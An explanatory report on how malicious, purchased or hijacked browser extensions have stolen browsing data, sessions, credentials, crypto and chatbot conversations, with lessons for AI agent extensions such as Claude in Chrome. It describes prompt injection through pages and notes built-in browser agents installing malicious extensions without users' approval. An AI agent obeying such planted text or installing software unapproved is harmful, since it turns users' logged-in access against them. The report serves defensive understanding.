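# Browser extension abuse and its lessons for AI agents that run as extensions

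## How browser extensions work and what an AI agent adds

A browser extension is a small program, installed in a web browser, that can add to or change what the browser and its pages do. Ad blockers and password managers are familiar examples. Extensions are useful largely because they can read and change the pages a person visits. For more than a decade, some people have built, bought or hijacked extensions to exploit that access.

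AI agents now run as extensions too. In an agent extension, an AI model reads pages and acts on them for the user, clicking and typing in accounts where the user is already logged in. The AI company Anthropic piloted one, Claude in Chrome, in 2025 and announced its general release, after a beta period, in August 2026 in *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. Anthropic's store listing, *Claude*, showed 9 million users in June 2026. The *Claude Chrome extension security report* from Extension Auditor, a firm that sells extension scans, put the count at 21 million by November.

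### The parts of an extension

Developers write extensions in the same languages as websites. Every extension also needs a manifest, a file that declares its permissions and parts. Google's *Get started*, an introduction for Chrome developers, describes these parts. Background code, which Chrome calls a service worker, reacts to browser events such as a tab closing. It can't directly access the contents of a page. For that access, the extension needs content scripts, which run inside the page. Many extensions also have a visible interface. In Claude in Chrome, this is a side panel that holds the chat and stays open beside the page while the user browses.

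A content script can read and change the page it runs in and pass information back to the rest of the extension. According to Google's *Content scripts*, Chrome keeps the script's variables separate from the page's so that they don't interfere. The script and the page's code still work on the same page contents, so the script can read whatever the page's author puts there.

A content script can use only a few of the browser's extension functions directly, so it sends messages to the background code, which has access to more of them and acts on its behalf. Google's *Message passing* tells developers to treat content scripts as less trustworthy than the background code, because a malicious page might take over the process in which they run. The background code should assume that an attacker could have written any message it receives from them.

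Google's *Cross-origin network requests* gives the example of an extension that looks up prices. In the flawed design, the content script sends a full web address to the background code, which fetches it. If a hostile page manages to forge such a message, it can make the extension fetch anything the extension can reach. Security engineers call an extension with this flaw a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone else can trick into using its legitimate authority for them. In the repaired design, the content script sends only an item number, and the background code builds the address itself.

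An extension can also receive messages from other extensions, programs installed on the computer, and websites listed in its manifest. If the manifest doesn't specify which outside senders are allowed, all other extensions can connect but web pages can't, according to Google's documentation. The receiving extension still needs code that listens for these messages.

### Origins, and the access that crosses them

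Browsers keep sites apart by origin, meaning the scheme, host name and port of a web address. A webmail page and a bank's page have different origins, so the same-origin policy prevents a script on one from reading the other, even if both are open in the same browser and the user is logged in to both. Without that rule, any page a person visited could fetch and copy their mail.

When an extension's content script makes a network request, Chrome treats the request as coming from the page, so the same-origin policy still applies. The extension's background code has its own origin, separate from every website, but Chrome lets it read from other origins where the extension has a host permission. A host permission lets an extension read and change pages on named sites, or on all sites.

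An extension with host permissions for all sites is therefore not bound by the separation between them. Its content scripts can run inside both the mail page and the bank page, and its background code can combine what they find. Google's *Chrome Web Store review process* says that such an extension can collect a browsing history, scrape data from banking sites or harvest credentials.

Extensions remain isolated from one another. *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (Gautam, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) explains that each extension has a unique origin, so a malicious one cannot open a password manager's store. But it can wait until the password manager fills a password into a login form, then read the password from the page.

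To measure how common such broad access was, the same researchers collected 101,414 extensions from the Chrome Web Store in August and September 2022 and read their manifests. About one in eight (12,576) could inject scripts into any web page, and 55 of those had at least half a million users. The researchers add that the malicious share is probably small. The figures are four years old and Chrome has since changed its extension rules, so they are more useful as a rough guide to scale than as a current count.

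### From submission to silent update

Users usually get Chrome extensions from the Chrome Web Store. When a developer uploads a package, automated tests first check that it installs on every supported platform. Bay (2026) announced this step in August in *Chrome Web Store updates*. The extension then goes through store review, the automated and human checks done before and after it is listed. Every submission gets the automated checks. Human reviewers look at some submissions, especially those that request sensitive permissions, according to Google's *Check on your review status*. Most reviews take a few days, but some take weeks. Google says that a new developer, a dangerous permission or a large code change can each prompt a closer look, and that established developers go through the same system. Google also re-examines published extensions from time to time.

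When a user installs an extension, Chrome turns the permissions it requests into short warnings. The warning for access to all sites is "Read and change all your data on all websites" (Rijo, 2026, *Browser extension permissions*). Some powerful permissions, including those for cookies and for injecting scripts, have no warning of their own. Once the user accepts, the extension gets access to all the sites it asked for unless the user narrows the list in the settings.

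After that, the extension updates without any action by the user, though the store reviews each new version. According to Google's *The Chrome Extension update lifecycle*, Chrome checks for updates at startup and every few hours, and installs one when the extension is idle. An extension is idle when its background code has stopped and none of its own pages, such as a side panel, is open. An agent extension that works for long stretches may rarely be idle, in which case its updates wait until the browser restarts. This would delay security fixes as well as bad versions.

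When an extension updates, whether Chrome asks the user to approve its permissions again depends on the warnings those permissions produce. Chromium's *Extension Permissions*, part of the documentation for the open-source project on which Chrome is built, explains that Chrome compares the warnings for the new version's permissions with those for all the permissions the user has ever granted the extension and not revoked. If the new version produces no additional warning, Chrome installs the update without asking again.

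| What the update changes | What Chrome does |
|---|---|
| Only the code | Installs it silently |
| Adds a permission that carries no warning | Installs it silently |
| Adds a permission that an already granted one covers | Installs it silently |
| Brings back a permission the user granted to an earlier version | Installs it silently |
| Adds an optional permission | Installs it silently, and asks when the extension first requests the permission |
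| Adds a permission that produces a new warning | Disables the extension until the user accepts |

Parts of that document are old, since it describes a 2018 Chrome feature as new. But its central rule still held in February 2025. In *Extension new permissions*, Lobanov (2025) asked on the Chromium developers' forum whether any added permission would trigger a prompt. Oliver Dunk replied that most permissions with a warning do, unless the user has already agreed to a broader permission.

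The exception matters most for extensions with the most access. According to Google's *Permission warning guidelines*, the permission to see the addresses of open tabs triggers no warning if the extension also has access to all sites. The cookie permission has no warning at all. So an extension that got access to all sites at installation could later add either permission without the user seeing a warning.

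Gautam and colleagues argue that the permission system limits supply-chain attacks, because an attacker who compromises an extension this way cannot change its manifest and has to work within the permissions it already holds. That seems right for an attacker who has slipped malicious code into a library the extension uses. But an attacker who controls the developer's store account can also edit the manifest, and the user gets a prompt only if the edit produces a new warning.

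Permission prompts also hurt honest developers. Maddock, the developer of a Chrome extension, described losing about 50,000 users after an update needed one more permission. He wanted only to allow pop-ups on a site, but the available permission also covered location, microphone and camera settings. He guesses that most of them had stopped using the extension long before but never removed it. Even so, a developer would learn from this to ask for every permission at the start.

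### One task, step by step

Claude in Chrome has the same parts as any other extension and a long list of permissions. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* listed fifteen in September 2026, with a reason for each. The scripting permission lets Claude read the text of pages. The debugger permission lets it control tabs through the browser's developer tools interface, which it uses to click, type and take screenshots. Others let it open and switch tabs, download files, run tasks on a schedule, show the side panel, detect high-risk sites, and exchange messages with Anthropic's other programs on the computer. The remaining seven cover storage, tab grouping, notifications and their sounds, screen size, and a label that identifies the extension to Anthropic's servers.

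Host permissions are missing from that list because a manifest declares them separately. Chrome lets an extension inject scripts only into sites it has access to, and temporary access covers only the tab the user is on. An agent that works across many tabs, on sites the user chooses, needs host permissions that come much closer to covering every site.

Suppose a person opens the extension's side panel and asks Claude to copy an invoice total from a supplier's portal into their employer's expense form. The extension takes a screenshot of the active tab. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* warns that whatever is visible in a tab where Claude is working becomes part of the conversation. The model runs on a server, so the request and the screenshot both leave the computer.

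The model answers with a tool call, which is a structured request for the extension to take one action, such as reading the page. The extension performs the action and sends the result back to the model. Anthropic states that web content reaches Claude through these tool results.

Agents differ in the form in which they receive a page's content. In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025) compares the options, drawing on his experience running a commercial browser agent. Screenshots preserve the page's visible layout, but the models he tried often missed small targets, such as the 24-pixel day cells in a date picker. Text is the alternative, but a page's raw code is far too long. One form field, labelled "Total Weight (kg)", took more than 100 lines. Browsers also keep an accessibility tree, a stripped-down description of the page meant for screen readers. In it, the same field took two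 entries, each with a reference number that the model can use to specify where to type. Many sites label their controls badly, however, so Vardanyan combined the tree with screenshots.

Once the model has found the invoice total, it sends the extension a command to open the expense form and enter the figure. Under the side panel's default setting, a separate classifier first compares the action with what the user asked for and blocks it if the two don't match. The extension then clicks or enters the text. The expense site receives this as part of the user's existing session, with the user's rights there. The extension sends the model an updated view of the page, the model returns another action, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. It can run while the user is in another tab, or on a schedule. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* also describes a mode in which the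 user approves each action.

An agent extension reads and changes pages as ordinary extensions do, but it uses a model to choose its actions. Chrome's current rules, known as Manifest V3, require all of an extension's logic to be in the package that the store reviews, and Google asks that each extension have a single, narrowly defined purpose. A reviewer can in principle read a coupon finder's code and learn what it will do on a shopping page. An agent extension's package contains general abilities to read, click and type. Which button it presses depends on an answer that the model produces on a server after the review, based partly on text that strangers wrote. Because that answer is data rather than code, it appears to satisfy the rule, but the review covers much less of what the extension will do.

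An agent extension also sends pictures of people's tabs to a remote server as part of its normal operation, which would look like spyware in a coupon finder. The Claude listing states that the extension handles personal communications, web history and website content.

### Agent extensions and built-in agents

Claude in Chrome is one of several AI agents that use a Chrome extension. OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, has an extension in the Chrome Web Store called OpenClaw in Chrome. OpenClaw's installer sends Chrome a request to add the extension, and the user has to approve it in the browser. Nanobrowser, an open-source project, is also a Chrome extension.

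A built-in agent ships as part of the browser. Vardanyan's examples are Perplexity's Comet, announced in July 2025, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, launched that October. Some companies now offer more than one way to run an agent in a browser. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic was adding a browser to its desktop app, with nothing to install. It was making this browser the default for tasks in the app, except for people who already used Anthropic's extension.

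Agent extensions and agents built into the browser go through much the same cycle of reading and acting, and deceptive pages are a problem for both. They differ in who sets their limits. An agent extension follows rules that the browser's maker wrote for all extensions. It needs a manifest, passes store review, updates through the store and shares the browser with the user's other extensions. The maker of a built-in agent also controls the browser, so it can give the agent powers that no manifest declares and build in restrictions that an extension cannot impose on itself.

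### Three threats

The extension itself can become malicious. Its developer may have planned this from the start, or the extension may go through a takeover, a change in who controls it, through a sale, a stolen account or a stolen publishing key. Whoever takes over gets every permission users have accepted and can send them updates without prompting them. With an agent extension, they also get working code for clicking and typing in users' logged-in accounts.

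A page can mislead an extension even when the extension's owner is still honest. The text an agent reads for a task arrives in the same conversation as the user's request, and someone can write a page, an email or a comment so that the model follows it as an instruction. This attack, called prompt injection, requires no flaw in the extension's code and no change to it, so someone reviewing the package would find nothing wrong.

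Other software may be able to send the agent instructions, including other extensions, websites it trusts, and programs on the same computer. Anthropic built Claude in Chrome to take tasks from its desktop app and from Claude Code, its programming tool, so refusing all outside instructions would break the product. The extension has to determine which instructions really come from the user.

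## What malicious extensions have done with access to web pages

Malicious extensions have used their access to web pages mainly to collect browsing data, steal logins, alter pages for fraud and, since chatbots became popular, copy people's conversations with them. Some have done several of these at once.

Most of the user numbers in these cases come from the stores' counts of users or downloads. They measure how many people had an extension, which can be far more than the number who lost money or control of an account. Much of the evidence comes from firms that sell protection against bad extensions and benefit when a case sounds large. But these firms usually publish enough technical detail for other researchers to check their findings, and the stores have usually responded by removing the extensions.

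### Collecting browsing data

A web address can reveal private information by itself. Some airlines have put passengers' names and booking numbers in their web addresses. Many services share a private file through a long, unguessable address, and anyone who has the address can open the file. An extension that reports every address a person visits therefore also gives away some of what is on those pages.

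*DataSpii* (Jadali, 2019) traced a large leak of this kind to eight Chrome and Firefox extensions, which sent their operators the addresses and titles of the pages people visited. Within an hour, customers of a service that Jadali called Company X could see the same data. Consumer Reports' *Google, Firefox Browser Extensions Expose Data of 4 Million People* identified Company X as the data broker Nacho Analytics and reported prices as low as $10 to $50. A customer could enter the name of any website and see other people's visits to it in the customer's own account on Google Analytics, a tool that site owners normally use to study their own traffic.

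Jadali tested this with a photo uploaded to Facebook under the "Only Me" privacy setting. He viewed it in a browser with one of the extensions, and the service delivered the photo's address to him within an hour. When he requested data for Atlassian, which hosts companies' project boards, he got 30,000 addresses from more than 1,400 of its customers' sites in two hours. The page titles included employees' tasks. Page titles from Kareo, a medical records service, included patients' names until Kareo removed them. Because the extensions ran inside employees' browsers, they also reported pages on companies' private networks that outsiders couldn't open.

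The eight extensions had about 4.2 million users in total, based on counts mostly from February and March 2019. Three of them account for roughly three-quarters of that total, and two had only nine users combined. Since the extensions collected data routinely, the total is probably a fair guide to how many people's browsing they recorded, but it doesn't measure how many people were harmed. Jadali found no malicious use of the data, although someone visited addresses on his bait site almost as soon as the extensions had collected them.

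It's debatable whether all eight extensions should be called malicious. Each disclosed in its terms, privacy policy or description that it might collect data, and four made an explicit effort to tell users. Company X maintained that millions of people had opted in and that the data was anonymous. But the promised filters missed personal information, and two of the extensions delayed collecting data, which makes the collection harder to detect.

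After Jadali reported one of the extensions, the browser's maker disabled it remotely. The extension stopped doing its advertised job but kept sending his browsing data until he removed it. Google and Mozilla later said the leaks had stopped, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Naked Security's *Browser plug-ins peddled personal data from over 4m browsers* pointed out that customers could keep the data they had already bought.

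An install count can also greatly overstate the damage. In July 2026 Google and Microsoft removed ModHeader, an extension with more than 1.6 million combined installations, after the security firm Stripe OLT found hidden code in it for collecting browsing history. ThaiCERT's *Google and Microsoft Remove ModHeader Extension After Hidden Code Found* (2026) reported that the code was switched off and that there was no evidence any data had left users' browsers, so there may have been no victims.

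### Stealing sessions and credentials

When a person logs in, the website gives the browser a session cookie, a small piece of data the browser sends with each request to show who is logged in. Someone who copies the cookie can often use the account without the password or second login step until the session ends.

*5 Malicious Chrome Extensions Enable Session Hijacking* (Pandya, 2026) described five extensions built around this kind of theft. Pandya works for Socket, a firm that sells software security tools. The extensions offered easier access to Workday, NetSuite and SuccessFactors, which employers use to manage staff and finances. Three of them copied session cookies and sent them to the operators' servers. These three checked the cookies every minute, so if a user logged out and in again, the operators soon had the new cookie. One of the three could also load a stolen cookie into another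 browser, which then opened the account without a login page.

The other two extensions blocked administrative pages in Workday. One blocked 44 pages and the other blocked 56, including those for changing a password, disabling an account and viewing sign-in history. An administrator using an affected browser might have noticed a break-in but been unable to stop it. The blocking worked only where the extension was installed, so the administrator could have reached the pages from a computer without it.

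The operators could profit from the accounts in several ways, since these systems hold payroll, banking and personal records. They may also have been renting out shared accounts. The store listings advertised "bulk premium tools" and a way to limit what users could do in them, and a rental service would want to load a login into a customer's browser and stop the customer from changing the password. Pandya treats the descriptions as a cover story. Even if the more innocent explanation is right, the extensions were sending session cookies to an outside server while their privacy policies denied collecting any data.

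The five extensions had just over 2,300 users in total, a small number compared with DataSpii's. That figure counts installations, not stolen accounts, and one stolen administrator account in a staff system can expose every employee's records. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Google Chrome Extensions Hijack Workday and Netsuite* reported that the extensions were no longer in the Chrome Web Store after Socket's disclosure. TechRadar's *These Chrome extensions spoof Workday, NetSuite, and others to trick victims* reported that third-party download sites still offered them.

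Other operators have stolen credentials on a much larger scale. Expert Insights' *Microsoft Pulls 119 Edge Extensions That Hid Credential-Stealing Code Inside Images* (June 2026) described a campaign that Microsoft traced back to at least 2021. The extensions posed as ad blockers, translators, VPNs and video downloaders, and provided real functions while stealing Google credentials, session cookies and WordPress administrators' logins. The operators published them through more than 90 developer accounts, and the extensions had up to 2.6 million installations in total.

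### Altering pages for fraud

Because content scripts can change pages, an extension can show the user something the website never sent. In the mildest version, the extension alters links to online shops. These shops pay commission to websites that send them buyers, and identify the sender by a code in the link. A malicious extension can replace that code with its operator's and collect the commission. LayerX, a browser security firm, found 17 extensions for Chrome, Firefox and Edge that hijacked such links and enabled advertising fraud. Users had downloaded them more than 840,000 times, according to TechRadar's *More malicious browser extensions uncovered*. The user may lose nothing, and the direct losses fall on shops, advertisers and whoever had earned the commission.

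A campaign that Socket reported in August 2026 aimed to take money from the users themselves. *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads* (Zanki, 2026) described 18 extensions for Chrome and one for Edge. The operators had created 14 of them and bought the other five from their developers. Each extension worked as advertised at first. Once it had users, an update added the malicious code.

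The operators' choice of products seems to have determined who their victims were. The Hacker News' *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Found With Wallet-Stealing and Crypto-Draining Code* (2026) lists 14 extensions that the operators created. Eight were cryptocurrency tools, such as price alerts and wallet checkers, and the other six were for people who work with advertising or website traffic. The malicious code targeted the same groups, with modules for emptying cryptocurrency wallets and taking business data from Facebook.

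According to CyberInsider, the extensions kept a connection open to their operators' servers, which could send them new modules to store and run. Manifest V3's ban on code from outside the reviewed package didn't stop this. The extensions also removed a protection that websites use to restrict which scripts can run on their pages, then inserted scripts of their own.

Socket found 16 modules in one extension. One showed fake recovery pages for Ledger and Trezor devices, which store cryptocurrency keys. Owners who lose a device can restore access with a list of 12 to 24 secret words, but so can anyone else who learns them. Another module drained wallets directly. Others copied logged-in sessions from exchanges such as Coinbase and Binance, or recorded what people typed into password, email and text fields on any site. One displayed a fake browser update with instructions to run a command, which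 could extend the attack from the browser to the whole computer.

The best-known of the purchased extensions unlocked right-clicking and copying on websites that had disabled them. It had about 70,000 Chrome users when the malicious code arrived, and its Edge version had about 10,000. TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (2026) counted all of them as theft victims in its headline, although the article described them as exposed. In *Superior*, an analysis for the anti-malware vendor Gridinsoft, Smith points out that the figures are the potential install base. The operators could choose which modules to send, so a user might have received only some of them, and many users presumably had no crypto wallet.

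Google removed the Chrome version. The Edge version was still active when Socket published its findings on August 27, and an update two weeks earlier had switched it to a new control server. TechSpot reported that both stores had removed the extensions by September 2, but copies could remain in users' browsers. Similarities in the code suggest that the campaign had been running since February 2024.

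### Copying conversations with chatbots

People tell chatbots about their health, money and work, often at length. These conversations appear on a web page, so an extension with access to the site can read all of them.

In December 2025, Koi, a firm that sells extension security, reported that Urban VPN Proxy was copying users' conversations with ten AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The extension was marketed as a free VPN, a service that routes a person's traffic through another server for privacy. Koi dated the copying to an update on July 9, 2025, which users would have received automatically. From then on, the extension intercepted traffic between the page and the AI service and extracted each prompt and answer. It did this even when the VPN was disconnected, and users could stop it only by uninstalling the extension.

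The conversations went to Urban VPN's servers. According to its privacy policy, the company shared browsing data with BiScience, an affiliated data broker that turned the data into commercial products, and the company also disclosed AI prompts "for marketing analytics purposes." So the profit came from selling information about users, as in DataSpii, but the information was much more intimate.

Urban VPN did disclose some of its data collection. The company mentioned processing AI chats in its setup prompt, though it presented this as part of protecting the user, and stated in its privacy policy that it collected prompts and answers. In the store listing, however, it declared that it didn't sell data to third parties outside approved uses. People who had installed the extension before July 2025 never saw the updated prompt. Malwarebytes, another security firm, called the case "data collection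 that is technically disclosed" but far outside what users would expect, in *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025). That seems fair, although "disclosed" overstates what the earlier users were told.

Koi found the same code in seven other listings from the publisher, including one for an ad blocker. The stores showed a total of just over 8 million users for the eight listings, four each for Chrome and Edge. That total would count anyone who had the extension in both browsers twice, and would include people who never used a chatbot and so had no conversations to collect. Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy was still live and carried Google's "Featured" badge when Koi published its findings. Malwarebytes described the Chrome listing in the past tense on December 18, which suggests it had been removed by then.

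Later that month, OX Security, which also sells security products, found two extensions that copied chats with less disclosure. According to its report *900K Users Compromised*, the extensions imitated an AI sidebar from the company AITOPIA and provided the same functions. They asked for consent to collect anonymous analytics, then copied ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations and the addresses of all open tabs, sending them to the operators' server every 30 minutes. Removing one extension opened the store page for the other.

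OX listed corporate espionage, identity theft, phishing and sale as possible uses of the data, but these outcomes are not documented. The often-quoted figure of 900,000 combines more than 600,000 users of one extension and 300,000 of the other. SecurityWeek's *Chrome Extensions With 900,000 Downloads Caught Stealing AI Chats* treated the figure as a count of downloads, "potentially impacting as many users," and reported that both extensions were no longer in the store.

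Microsoft examined the same campaign and saw activity in more than 20,000 organizations' accounts, which is better evidence of exposure than a download count. It described the stolen material as excerpts of chats, whereas OX described complete conversations. Microsoft also found that users could decline the collection at first, but later updates switched it back on.

Microsoft also noticed that, in some cases, browsers with built-in agents had downloaded these extensions without the user's explicit approval. It took this as a sign of how convincing the extensions' names and descriptions were. An honest agent could therefore give a malicious extension the same access to pages that a user would give by mistakenly installing it.

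### Conventional and agent extensions as attackers' tools

All of these cases involved conventional extensions, so a comparison with a malicious or hijacked agent extension must rest mainly on how the two are built. Much of what an attacker could do with an agent extension has already been done with conventional ones, which have read pages behind logins, copied sessions, changed what users see and taken new instructions from remote servers. Their content scripts can also press buttons and submit forms in the user's session.

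An ordinary browser extension can make a trustworthy chatbot's answers harmful, even when no AI agent is involved. *Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental extension that inserted security flaws into the program code ChatGPT gave its users. In a small study, ten of the 13 participants who tried the extension didn't notice the flaws, although the researchers had recruited people with experience in programming and cybersecurity. The extension needed access only to the ChatGPT page, the clipboard and the researchers' own server, much less than many popular extensions request.

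An attacker who controls an agent extension can have it make decisions on sites the attacker never studied. Conventional attacks depend heavily on preparation for specific sites. Urban VPN Proxy had a separate script for each AI service it targeted, and the extensions aimed at Workday had lists of pages to block. Such code may stop working if a site changes its layout. A model can navigate an unfamiliar site, pick out the one message that matters and use what it learned on another site. This could make it worthwhile to attack a small company's supplier portal, even one too small for anyone to have written code for it.

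But that advantage comes from the model, and a conventional extension could use a model too. With access to all sites, it could send page text to a model on the attacker's server and carry out the actions the model returned. Hijacking an agent extension mainly saves the attacker from building this system and persuading people to install it. However, if the hijacked extension still relies on the original company's model, the model may refuse a request, and the company may detect the misuse and cut off access. An attacker who switches to another model avoids these problems but has to pay for that model and send the data somewhere new.

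Data leaving the browser is also harder to interpret when an agent extension sends it, because these extensions normally send page contents to a server. The AITOPIA case shows a mild form of this problem, since the genuine sidebar also stores users' chats on its company's servers, and says so. The imitations differed in that they took conversations from other companies' sites and sent them to an undisclosed destination. If an attacker hijacked an agent extension, an unfamiliar destination would still be a useful clue, unless the attacker also controlled the company's servers.

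The third difference is how closely the attacker's actions can resemble the user's. A thief who loads a stolen cookie into another computer may leave a strange location in the account's sign-in history, which is one of the pages the Workday extensions blocked. Any malicious extension can avoid this by acting inside the user's browser. Web pages can still detect clicks generated by an ordinary script, but an agent extension with the debugger permission can send input through the developer tools interface, and that input generally passes as real. Other extensions can request the same permission, although it would look out of place in most of them. An agent's user also expects to see tabs open and forms fill themselves in, and may have asked for similar tasks many times. If the agent made an unauthorized payment, the user and the bank could have trouble telling it apart from one the user had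 requested.

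## How trusted extensions pass into hostile hands

The operator of a new malicious extension has to persuade people to install it. Taking over an extension that people already use avoids most of that work. Some attackers buy one from its developer. Others trick the developer into giving them access to the store, or steal the key that a company uses to publish new versions. Sometimes an owner who has run a harmless extension for years starts to abuse it. In all these cases, users receive the malicious version as a routine update.

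### Buying the users

The trade in extensions drew wide attention in January 2014. Amit Agarwal, a technology blogger, had spent an hour writing a Chrome extension that let people subscribe to websites in the news reader Feedly, and it had gained more than 30,000 users. He described selling it in Digital Inspiration's *I Sold a Chrome Extension but it was a bad decision*. A stranger emailed him a four-figure offer, and he accepted, received the money through PayPal and transferred the extension to the buyer's Google account. A month later, an update began replacing links on the pages users visited with links that earned the new owner commission.

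Google removed Agarwal's former extension and another, Tweet This Page, after users complained about unwanted ads. Each had fewer than 100,000 users, according to *Adware companies buying up Chrome extensions to inject ads* (Tyson, 2014). Users never learned when an extension changed owners, according to a news report quoted in *Adware Vendors Buy and Abuse Chrome Extensions* (Schneier, 2014).

The buyer could have written a similar extension in an afternoon, but it would have had no users. The purchase gave the buyer access to 30,000 browsers that would install the next version automatically, with the permissions their users had already accepted. If the offer was in dollars, the price was between 3 and 33 cents per user.

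Such offers became routine. In *Monetization Emails to Extension Developers* (2021), a thread on the Chromium developers' forum, one developer reported receiving more than 50 by email. "I guess what they are really trying to buy are my users," the developer wrote. The developer's extensions were all open source, so anyone could have copied the code for free.

The Great Suspender was also open source. It suspended unused browser tabs to save memory and had about two million users. In June 2020 its creator, Dean Oemcke, handed it to a new maintainer. His announcement mentioned a purchase but didn't identify the buyer. McConnell, one of the few people who investigated what happened next, told the story in *Malware in open-source web extensions* (2021). HotHardware's *Google Yanks Great Suspender Extension From Chrome Web Store Over Malware Threat* dated the sale to late 2020, but McConnell's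 account is more detailed and closer to the events.

In October 2020, the new owner released a version that didn't match the public code. It loaded a script disguised as a well-known website traffic tracker from an outside server. Shortly before, the owner had made minor changes that seemed to justify adding permission to intercept web requests. McConnell discovered the problem only because he was bored and looked for a list of changes.

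The investigators never established exactly what the script did. When they requested it directly, the server sent a harmless version. They suspected advertising fraud and feared that the script was also stealing logins, but couldn't prove either. People who learned of the problem usually removed the extension and left the discussion, so the warnings kept losing attention.

A month after the malicious release, the owner published a version without the script. Most existing users never got it, apparently because the malicious version had turned off automatic updates. Microsoft had meanwhile stopped people from installing the extension in Edge, according to HotHardware. Google didn't remove it from Chrome until February 4, 2021, about four months after the malicious release. The next day, the extension was still available in Edge's own store, according to CNCF's *The Great Suspender* (2021),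 so Microsoft's block may have covered only some versions.

A developer may sell an extension without being careless or greedy. McConnell also described how Hugo Xu, the developer of Nano Defender, sold it and a companion ad blocker because he could no longer keep up with the work. Nano Defender had more than 200,000 users and helped them get past websites' blocks on ad blockers. The buyers began collecting users' data almost at once.

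In a more recent case, the developer seems to have planned to sell from the start. QuickLens, which let people search for images with Google Lens, appeared in the Chrome Web Store on October 9, 2025. Two days later, its developer listed it on a marketplace for extensions (The Hacker News, 2026). The owner named on the store page changed on February 1, 2026, and a malicious update followed on February 17. By then the extension had about 7,000 users and a "Featured" badge from Google.

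The update kept the image search working. It also removed protections that websites use to control which scripts can run on their pages, and checked a server every five minutes for new code. ShotBird, the same developer's screenshot extension, had only 800 users. It also changed owners and turned malicious, showing a fake Chrome update that led Windows users to install malware. The researchers concluded that the same attacker controlled both extensions. There is no evidence that the seller knew what the buyer intended. The case suggests that even an extension with a few hundred users can be valuable to an attacker who can move from the browser to the rest of the computer.

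### Tricking the developer

Other attackers take over an extension without buying it. On December 24, 2024, an employee of Cyberhaven, which sells data-protection software, received an email about the company's Chrome extension. According to heise online's *Login data and chatGPT keys targeted*, the emails in this campaign seemed to come from Google's store team and threatened to remove the extension unless the developer accepted a policy.

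The link led to a real Google page where people approve other applications' access to their accounts. The application requesting access had a harmless name, "Privacy Policy Extension," but approval would let it "see, edit, update, or publish" the developer's extensions. The employee approved it.

Cyberhaven (2024) reported that the employee had two-step login and Google's strongest account protection turned on, but Google never asked for the second step. The attacker didn't learn the employee's password and didn't need it, because the employee had given the application its own access. The attacker then copied a clean version of Cyberhaven's extension, added malicious code and uploaded the result, which passed store review and replaced the real extension.

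Cyberhaven's chief executive reported the timing in *Cyberhaven’s Chrome extension security incident and what we’re doing about it* (Ting, 2024). The malicious code was active from 1:32 a.m. UTC on December 25 until 2:50 a.m. on December 26, a little over 25 hours. Cyberhaven detected it at 11:54 p.m. on December 25 and removed the package within an hour, so the code seems to have stayed active in some browsers for about two hours after the removal.

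The attacker mainly wanted Facebook advertising accounts. When a logged-in user visited Facebook, the extension copied the session cookies, an access token and details of the user's business and advertising accounts. It also watched for certain QR codes on Facebook pages, which Cyberhaven believed would help the attacker get past further login checks.

The browser security firm LayerX (2024) put the extension's users at more than 400,000 and presumed that all were affected. The number affected is probably lower, because only browsers that updated during those 25 hours received the malicious version, and it took Facebook data only from people who used Facebook while it was installed.

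Cyberhaven's *Additional data recently discovered via telemetry gathered by our 24.10.6 extension* (2025) reports that a few machines received settings aimed at ChatGPT instead. The code couldn't send any data with those settings. Cyberhaven gave the share as 0.0002% of affected machines, which is less than one machine in 400,000, so the figure is probably a mistake.

Cyberhaven hired the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, which identified more than 30 other extensions as potentially compromised, with over 2.6 million users in total, according to Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025). The security company Sekoia suspected that the campaign had been running since 2023. But outsiders may not have taken over all of these extensions. SecurityWeek reported that some developers had added the data-gathering code to their own extensions, using a kit that pays developers to include it. Users of those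 extensions still lost data.

### Stealing the publishing key

Many companies publish new versions automatically, using a program that identifies itself to the store with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can submit an update without logging in as an employee.

Trust Wallet, which makes software for holding cryptocurrency, lost control of the key for publishing its browser extension in the Chrome Web Store in late 2025. The company traced the loss to Sha1-Hulud, an attack that spread malicious code through packages that many companies' programmers use. In November 2025 the attack exposed secrets stored in Trust Wallet's GitHub account, which gave the attacker the key and the extension's source code. The company had "high confidence" in this explanation when it published it, but was still investigating.

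The attacker used the source code to build a version that collected the secrets controlling users' wallets. After this version passed store review on December 24, the store released it automatically. Trust Wallet required its own staff to approve each release, but the attacker had bypassed the company's publishing process, which included that check.

The first public reports of stolen funds came on December 25. Trust Wallet re-released its last clean version under a new number and announced the problem only once the update was available. The company identified 2,520 drained wallets and losses of about $8.5 million, and promised to reimburse users. It received more than 5,000 claims, many of them apparently duplicates or attempts to collect other people's money.

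The extension had about a million users, according to Wright, an editor at the cryptocurrency site CryptoSlate. Only users who opened it and logged in during the affected period were at risk, but victims lost an average of nearly $3,400 per drained wallet. That helps explain why attackers would target a single extension's key.

### Waiting, then changing the extension

The danger in Clean Master, a tool with more than 200,000 installations, seems to have come from its own publisher. Koi attributed the extension to a group it named ShadyPanda, which turned Clean Master and four other extensions malicious in mid-2024. Three of the five had been in the stores since 2018 or 2019, and all had behaved legitimately for years. By the time of the malicious update, the five had more than 300,000 installations.

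After the update, the extensions contacted a server every hour for new instructions. They recorded every site the user visited and could also change pages or steal logins. If someone opened the browser's developer tools to inspect an extension, it switched to harmless behavior.

Koi described ShadyPanda as a seven-year campaign that infected 4.3 million users. The seven years start with the first uploads in 2018, but the earliest abuse Koi described was in 2023, when 145 wallpaper and productivity extensions inserted commission codes into shopping links. About four million of the 4.3 million installations belong to five other Edge extensions, which the publisher of Clean Master's Edge version launched around 2023. One of these, WeTab, had three million. Koi called two of the five comprehensive spyware, but didn't say they had operated legitimately for years first. So roughly 300,000 installations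 fit the pattern of a long wait followed by a hostile update.

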